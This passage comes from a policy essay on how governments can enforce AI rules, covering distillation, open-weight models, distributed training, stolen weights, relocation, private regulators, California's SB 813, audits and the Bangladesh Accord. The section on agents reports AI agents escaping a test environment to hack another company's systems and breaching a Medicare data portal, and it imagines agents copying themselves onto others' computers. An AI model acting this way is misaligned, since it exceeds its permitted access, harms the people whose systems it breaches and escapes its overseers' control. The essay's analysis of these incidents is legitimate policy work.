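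The American developers have more practical power, since they can refuse to serve a suspicious customer. They also have a stronger motive than chip sellers, because a distiller uses the tokens it buys to build a rival product, while a chip buyer is usually just a good customer. One of The Business Times' sources attributes the delay to GLM-5.5 partly to better safeguards against distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers as under pressure from both the US government and their American rivals. The evidence for a slowdown is recent and mostly anonymous, but it suggests that companies can enforce a restriction that courts could not.

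Distillation can also weaken safety rules. Suppose an American regulator requires a domestic developer to train its model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks. A foreign company might copy the model's programming skill without the refusals, and the regulator would have no power to make that company add them.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run or alter it. Enforcement is fairly easy before publication, because the developer is usually a known company and its home state can order it to test the model or keep the weights private. After publication, a court can still fine the developer, but it can't undo the release. Thousands of people may have copies, and some will have removed the safeguards.

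The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading closed models. The gap may be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, wrote in late November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind their competitors. This is a forecast about Chinese models in general, so it gives only a rough idea of the gap for open-weight ones.

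A regulator can use the lag to prepare. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. With a lag of nine months, an open-weight model equally good at finding software vulnerabilities would arrive around January 2027. In the meantime, software companies could fix their products and the US government could decide what to do about Mythos. The government could order Anthropic to withdraw Mythos from the market, as it did in June, but it would have no such power over the open-weight equivalent. Any advantage from regulating the leading models strictly might therefore last less than a year.

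Governments can then regulate only those who run the model. They could forbid cloud companies and large websites to host a version they judged too dangerous. This would probably keep it from most ordinary users, but not from a criminal group with its own computers. Barnett points out that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a cluster of only a few. Monitoring its training might involve a handful of data centres, whereas controlling its use would mean monitoring a great many small clusters. Barnett would therefore rather prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models than try to contain them later.

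Open-weight models also help weak regulators. An agency with no power over a foreign developer can still download such a model and test it without asking for access, though it cannot make the developer fix any problems it finds.

### Training across many small sites

Rules on large training runs assume that the chips are in a few big data centres. A group that trained a model on chips in many places, connected over the internet, might avoid both inspectors and any limit on the size of a single cluster. Enforcement would fail at detection, since each site could look like an ordinary business using a modest amount of electricity.

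Several groups have already openly trained models this way. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 10 billion parameters that the start-up trained on a trillion tokens, using computers on three continents. By a common rule of thumb, which multiplies parameters by tokens by six, the training took about 6 × 10²² operations. The table compares that run with some of the limits and models described earlier. The last column shows how many clusters of 16 H100s, the largest that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would leave unmonitored, would be needed to do the same work in 30 days if slow connections did not delay them.

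| Training run or limit | Operations | Clusters of 16 H100s needed for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty requires approval | 10²² | 1 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | 4 |
| Draft treaty prohibits training | 10²⁴ | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 240 |
| EU presumes systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 600 |
| A 10²⁶ frontier run | 10²⁶ | 6,000 |

INTELLECT-1, now two years old, used about 1/1,700 of the computation in the last row. Larger distributed runs have probably followed, but frontier runs have grown too, so distributed runs would have had to grow enormously to catch up. Coordinating thousands of hidden sites would also be much harder than the table implies. The chips have to exchange results throughout training, home and office connections are slow, and every additional site adds another person who might reveal the operation. For now, distributed training threatens a strict limit like the treaty's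 more than it threatens rules aimed at the largest developers.

That could change as algorithms improve, since a dangerous model would then need fewer sites. Barnett suggests that governments could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters or lower their maximum size. They could also ask internet providers or intelligence agencies to look for patterns of data transfer typical of distributed training. Each measure would extend monitoring to more people who are doing nothing wrong, and Barnett concedes that a competent adversary might defeat the internet providers' checks.

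Large developers also sometimes split a training run between several of their own data centres. This does little to hide the run, because the buildings are big and the company keeps records of what happens in all of them.

### Stolen models

A criminal or foreign government that steals a model gets all of it, often without the safeguards that the developer applies when it sells access. The developer may discover the theft from its own records, but punishing the thief afterwards would not recover the copies.

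Barnett describes a related problem between governments. A state that trained a dangerous model and then agreed to delete it might be unable to prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy, even if it had. The weights of the best open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Rival states might keep their own dangerous models in case the first state had lied.

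Model weights have leaked in at least one well-known case. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its new language model, LLaMA, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online, as The Verge reported at the time. LLaMA was not especially dangerous, and Meta itself published the weights of its successor. No company has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights, but this is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because a successful thief would want to stay unnoticed.

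A US rule from January 2025 would have placed export controls on the weights of some advanced models, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. The remote-access rule formally removes the export category for weights, according to Morrison Foerster. Theft remains a crime under other laws, so the change affects legal transfers more than stolen copies. But BIS has lost a tool designed to control exports of weights just as it is tightening control of the chips that run the models.

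### Agents and late warnings

When an AI agent causes harm, a court normally looks for the person or company that ran it. The court would have no one to sanction if the operator had disappeared, or if the agent had copied itself onto other people's computers and was paying its own costs. Police would then have to target what the agent depended on, such as its machines, accounts and source of money. No publicly known incident in 2026 went that far, and in each major case a large American company owned the agent.

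Governments still learned about some of these incidents late. The OpenAI models that hacked into Hugging Face in July had escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. OpenAI confirmed the attack within days, and Stan called it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test environment to attack another company's live systems. But a different OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

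The prime minister described the breach's direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June. Some of the delay is understandable, because a company may need weeks to notice an unusual action among millions and find out whom it affected. But during those weeks or months, the victims could not check their systems, and regulators could not ask other developers whether they had the same problem.

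All of this happened even though OpenAI was within reach of American officials. California has since sued the company over its agents' hacking, as Johnson also reported. The state could identify the defendant, and its courts could order it to pay. Detection was the weakest part of enforcement, because the evidence was in OpenAI's logs and outsiders saw only what the company disclosed. For Australia, the company and most of its records were also in another country. If a harmful agent had no owner, no company could disclose what it did, and governments might learn about it only from its victims.

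### Would developers move to lenient countries?

Strict AI rules could drive developers abroad, as opponents of regulation often warn, much as bank deposits moved to offshore havens without treaties. But depositors can move their money without moving themselves, and a frontier developer would be harder to relocate because it needs chips, electricity, skilled staff and customers.

Chips are a developer's strongest tie to the United States. American export rules still apply to the chips in other countries, so a developer that moved abroad would remain subject to much of the regulation. The November rule exempts customers with headquarters in the United States from the new licence requirement for Singapore and Malaysia. An American developer that moved its headquarters to Singapore to escape domestic rules would lose that exemption, and its suppliers would need a licence to send it advanced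 chips there. A Chinese company would also gain nothing by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore, because the rule is based on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters.

Power and buildings tie a developer to a place less strongly, because it can train in one country and keep its offices in another. Chinese companies did this by moving their computing to South-East Asia, where the chips were available, while staying in China. A rule that applies only where training takes place is therefore easier to avoid than one that applies to the company wherever it trains. If California restricted training in its own data centres, developers could probably keep living and working there while they trained in Texas or abroad.

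Staff are slower to move than money because researchers have families, visas and colleagues, and many would have offers from a competitor that was staying. Barnett notes that few people can advance the most capable models, so other governments would probably notice if a country recruited many of them for a secret programme. They would easily notice an open programme but might not be able to stop it.

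A country keeps some leverage over a developer that has left if the developer still has customers there. The EU's AI Act covers models that companies offer in Europe, wherever they were developed, so a company that moved to avoid it would also have to give up European sales. This leverage is weak over companies with little business in Europe to protect, such as Clearview, which has not paid its fines. A developer with millions of European subscribers would find such fines much harder to ignore.

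There are few documented cases of AI developers moving abroad. The best-known is Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent, which moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. The move is poor evidence that developers relocate to avoid safety rules, because Manus built its product on other companies' models and so had no large training clusters to relocate, and because the move brought it closer to American investors and technology. No leading American developer is known to have moved its headquarters abroad to avoid safety rules. But no country has yet imposed rules as strict as a ban on large training runs, so the lack of relocations is little evidence of how developers would respond to such rules.

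Smaller companies can move more easily. A firm that adapts an open-weight model needs few chips and might have a dozen employees, so it could move to a country with no AI rules within weeks. Many of these firms present little danger, and a regulator could reasonably let them leave. It would have more reason to worry if an open-weight model became capable of serious harm, because the firms best able to leave could then take a dangerous model with them.

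## Arrangements that need less from the state

A government that can't hire enough specialists, or can't reach a foreign developer, may still get others to do some of the enforcement. Insurers could inspect companies, and chips with built-in limits could stop some violations automatically. Other proposals rely on private regulators, auditors, employees, customers or neighbouring governments. Each would reduce the state's work but still leave some that only the state can do.

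### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose that governments license private organisations to regulate AI. The government would set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. The private regulators would write detailed requirements for achieving it, monitor the companies that hire them and, with the government's authorisation, fine those companies. Every company in the field would have to hire a regulator but could switch to a cheaper or more efficient one. Hadfield and Clark expect this market to attract investment in new tools for overseeing AI, which they think public agencies are bad at developing. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies these regulators would oversee.

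Private regulators might win clients by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark want them to compete on cost while the government holds them all to the same results. Officials might audit random samples of transactions from a regulator's client banks, for example, and revoke its licence if they found too much money laundering. The state therefore still needs people who can measure results, and the will to revoke a licence. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had no formal government oversight and were legally protected when their ratings were wrong. They also cite the US aviation authority, whose underfunded oversight of Boeing had drawn repeated warnings from government inspectors before the 737 MAX crashes.

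Officials can measure accident rates fairly easily, but not the danger of a frontier model. In one of Hadfield and Clark's examples, private firms test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a government expert group decides whether their tests justify "high confidence" that it couldn't. Officials can't wait for a catastrophe to learn which firm was lax, so they would have to judge the firms' methods, which takes much the same expertise as judging the model.

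How much this reduces the state's work also depends on the number of companies. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government might oversee five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. That would make it much easier to oversee the many businesses that use AI to screen job applicants. But if there are only five to ten frontier developers, officials would have about as many regulators to oversee as developers. Hadfield and Clark also acknowledge that two or three developers would be too few to support a competitive market of regulators.

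### Protection from lawsuits as a reward

Ball draws heavily on this model but makes participation voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies, which would audit each participating developer once a year. A certified developer could not be sued over harm that customers caused by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, where fraud victims can't sue the phone company.

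If the commission revoked a private body's licence, all of the body's clients would lose their legal protection, so careful developers would have a reason to avoid a lax body. Suppose a developer saves $20 million a year by choosing a lax body, and its legal protection is worth $500 million. Suppose also that each year there is a 10% chance that another client's accident will expose the body as lax. If the commission always revoked the licence after such an accident, the developer's expected loss would be $50 million a year, and it would avoid the lax body. If the commission revoked the licence only a quarter of the time, the expected loss would fall to $12.5 million, less than the developer would save by choosing the lax body. Like Gujarat's pollution board, the commission might hesitate to use so harsh a penalty, because revocation would also hurt developers that had done nothing wrong.

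### California's SB 813

A California bill, SB 813, would have put a version of this idea into law. Fathom, an organisation where Ball is a fellow, sponsored the bill and hoped to become one of the private regulators, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Under the March 2025 version, the state's attorney general would have designated the regulators for three years at a time. Certification would have protected developers, and businesses using their models, from claims for injury or property damage unless the misconduct was intentional. In the committee's hypothetical example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer.

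The analysis also questioned whether the attorney general had the staff and technical knowledge to supervise private regulators. The bill would have let these regulators audit their own independence from the industry. The bill was meant to use outside expertise, but the state would have needed its own expertise to choose the experts.

The bill's author agreed to weaken the protection to a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which victims could rebut. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called the cost to the state's justice department unknown but potentially significant, and the committee held the bill. The versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators later removed the presumption.

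California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a reduced version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Developers do not have to hire one. If a developer is sued, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A companion law, AB 1405, requires a public registry of AI auditors by 2029 and will bar unregistered auditors from auditing compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

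| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball | SB 813 in March 2025 | SB 813 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the private bodies | Government | Government commission | Attorney general | Government Operations Agency |
| Whether developers must take part | Yes | No | No | No |
| Who pays | Developers | Presumably developers | Presumably developers | Developers may pay, but not according to the result |
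| What developers gain | Permission to operate | Protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse | Protection from nearly all injury and damage claims | Evidence they can use in court |
| What a lenient body risks | Its licence | Its licence and its clients' protection | Its designation | Its designation |

The signed law will give California approved verifiers but doesn't require anyone to use them. Nine days after signing it, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November the state announced its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

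### Does private governance weaken the state?

The policy researcher Anton Leicht criticised the original bill in *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, published in The Dispatch. He argued that developers would volunteer for private oversight only if they feared lawsuits, so the scheme would work best while liability law stayed unpredictable, and legislators would have less reason to improve that law. Officials who no longer dealt with developers directly would also lose touch with the technology, weakening state capacity. Leicht added that private regulators have no legal power to stop a reckless release. A developer that expects its next model to transform the world may not care much about a lawsuit that ends years later.

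The best reply is to make private oversight compulsory, as Hadfield and Clark propose. It would then no longer depend on the fear of lawsuits, and legislators could reform liability law without driving developers out of the scheme. A law could also forbid developers to release a model until a licensed regulator had approved it.

The worry about public expertise is harder to answer. Hadfield and Clark say that governments would still need their own technical staff. They also argue that having several private regulators would give officials more than one source of information, and that rivals would have a reason to expose one another's cheating. But a legislature looking for savings could adopt private regulation and neglect the public staff needed to oversee it. Hadfield and Clark concede that their model can't make up for a lack of political will. Leicht accepts private governance if the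 state expands its own capacity at the same time, which is roughly what California now says it will do.

### Auditors and whistleblowers

Audits require the state to build less, because the auditor only examines the company and reports, and existing authorities act on the findings. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require them for frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the Illinois bill, which requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year and provide whatever material the audit reasonably requires. The Illinois attorney general can see the full report, and the public gets a summary. Someone in the attorney general's office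 still has to understand the report and be willing to sue.

Illinois lets developers hire their own auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Anthropic has suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators. Developers would then no longer pay their evaluators directly, but they might still choose them. There may also be too few auditors. Industry groups opposing AB 1405 called AI auditing "virtually non-existent". They had an interest in saying so, but the committee's analysis also treats the lack of professional standards as the main obstacle to compulsory audits.

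Whistleblowers can detect violations with even fewer resources, because they already work inside the company. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Courts still have to protect employees from retaliation, and an official has to follow up on the tip. If the official's superiors are the problem, as CBS's sources allege is the case at the US Commerce Department, employees also need a way to reach the legislature or another agency.

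Paying whistleblowers might encourage more people to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. But SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000 per violation, less than many senior engineers at frontier developers earn in a year. Legislators would need to raise the penalties or create a separate reward fund to make the offer attractive.

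### Factory safety in Bangladesh

The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh is a rare case of effective private enforcement in a state with few inspectors. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, dozens of clothing brands signed the Accord with two global union federations. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the Accord covered about 1,600 factories.

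The brands paid for the programme, and an independent chief inspector ran it. Engineers examined the factories and published their findings. A factory that refused to make repairs lost the business of every signatory, while brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the work. By the Accord's own figures, factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections by the time the five-year agreement ended in 2018. Many factories missed their deadlines, and expensive equipment such as fire alarm systems took especially long.

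The brands had also accepted binding arbitration. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could win an award and ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce it under the New York Convention, a treaty on arbitration. In 2016 the unions brought two cases at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million. The threat was credible because the brands had assets in countries with working courts, which gave the Accord enforcement capacity that Bangladesh lacked.

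The Accord still depended partly on the Bangladeshi state, because a state too weak to inspect its factories may still be able to stop others from inspecting them. After a dispute with a factory owner, a court in Dhaka ordered the Accord to close its local office. After long negotiations, a new body with factory owners on its board took over the inspections in 2020.

AI developers could make their safety promises enforceable in the same way, by signing contracts with an outside body that could take them to arbitration. The Accord's other sanction would be harder to copy. Brands could drop a factory and use another, but a frontier developer has few rivals, and its many customers would struggle to organise a boycott. Large cloud companies could cut off a small AI firm much more easily, though some have invested in the leading developers and might not want to act against them.

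### Sharing inspectors between countries

Countries that can't afford a competent regulator could share one. In *Global AI Governance*, a post on the University of Oxford's law blog, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer approve of the EU's decision to put one AI Office in charge of general-purpose models, because it spares each member state from recruiting its own specialists. A small country that could afford only five specialists couldn't fill the six-person test team in the earlier licensing example. Twenty such countries could staff a joint office of 100, slightly more than the technical staff of Britain's AI Security Institute.

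A joint office still needs each government to carry out its decisions, and members have to agree on who leads. Under European data protection law, for example, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base usually leads the case, so Ireland is responsible for many of the largest American technology companies. Other regulators have complained that Ireland decides cases too slowly. A country that hosts a company's offices may also be reluctant to upset it.

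Countries can pool less than this, as they do when their ports share inspection results but detain ships separately. Hadfield and Clark suggest something similar for private regulators. If seven operated internationally, each country could license only those whose methods it trusted, and a poorer country could rely on checks that richer ones had already made. This would cost little, but the checks might miss local problems, such as a model that refuses dangerous requests in English but answers them in Bengali.

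### Conditions on market access

Hacker and colleagues distinguish developer states, mainly the United States and China, from deployer states, whose companies mostly adapt and use models built elsewhere. Deployer states can regulate these local companies without foreign help. Such companies also tend to be smaller than frontier developers, so they have less power to resist regulation and compete less with the regulator for staff. Law-abiding firms have a reason to report rivals that break the rules. If a bank is liable for its chatbot's mistakes, it may demand better documentation or a safer model from the developer, so a domestic rule can influence a company in California. The state still needs ordinary inspectors and courts, and the bank can't fix some dangers because they lie in the model itself.

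A state can regulate the developer directly by making compliance a condition of selling in its market. This works if leaving would cost the developer more than complying. If compliance costs $50 million a year and the country brings in $10 million a year in profit, the developer would leave. If ten such countries adopted the same rule, the developer would comply, because it would be spending $50 million to keep $100 million. If each country wrote a different rule that cost $50 million to follow, the developer would leave all ten.

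Two disputes from 2023 show that a state's leverage over a company depends on the product. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, with more privacy information and an age check. Canada passed a law to make large platforms pay news publishers, and Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there instead of paying. Canada is a rich country, but news was worth little to Meta. A small state that depends on a foreign AI service might have even less leverage, because losing the service would hurt it more than losing the market would hurt the developer.

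A state that uses market access as leverage still needs to be able to keep a product out. If a developer ignores the rule and keeps serving customers over the internet, the state would have to block its website or payments to it. The developer of an open-weight model may have no sales in the country to lose.

Hacker and colleagues think only a handful of states can enforce their digital rules abroad. They advise other states to form coalitions in international standards bodies, where each national member usually has one vote. The EU's AI Act gives such standards legal weight, because a company that follows recognised standards is presumed to comply with the Act. Small countries would still have to send experts who could influence the drafting, and would depend on a large market such as the EU to give developers a reason to follow the standards.

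Governments can also set conditions as customers. California requires AI companies seeking state contracts to address risks such as bias and harmful content, according to StateScoop. Refusing a contract is much easier than collecting a fine, but purchasing officials must be able to tell whether a company's assurances are true.

### Preparing for AI that no one controls

None of these arrangements does much about a dangerous model that criminals already have. Society can still limit the damage by repairing software, keeping backups, confirming large payments through a second channel, and preparing hospitals for outbreaks. These measures don't require finding the model or its user. If 1,000 attacks a year each have a 10% chance of succeeding and each success costs $1 million, the expected damage is $100 million. Cutting the success rate to 2% reduces the damage to $20 million, the same benefit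 as stopping 80% of the attackers.

Such measures depend more on the state's capacity to run public services than on its enforcement capacity. In May 2017 the WannaCry computer virus spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched about two months earlier. It still disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts, according to the National Audit Office, because many organisations had not installed the patch or protected their networks. Poorer states often have older systems and fewer technicians, so a lag of several months between frontier and open-weight models may be too short for them to prepare.

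Some protections also bring back the need to enforce rules. Many companies that make DNA to order voluntarily screen requests for dangerous sequences, but a determined buyer can look for one that doesn't. If a government made screening compulsory, it would have to inspect suppliers and punish those that skipped it. There are far fewer suppliers to watch than people who can run an open-weight model, but one careless supplier abroad could defeat the rule.
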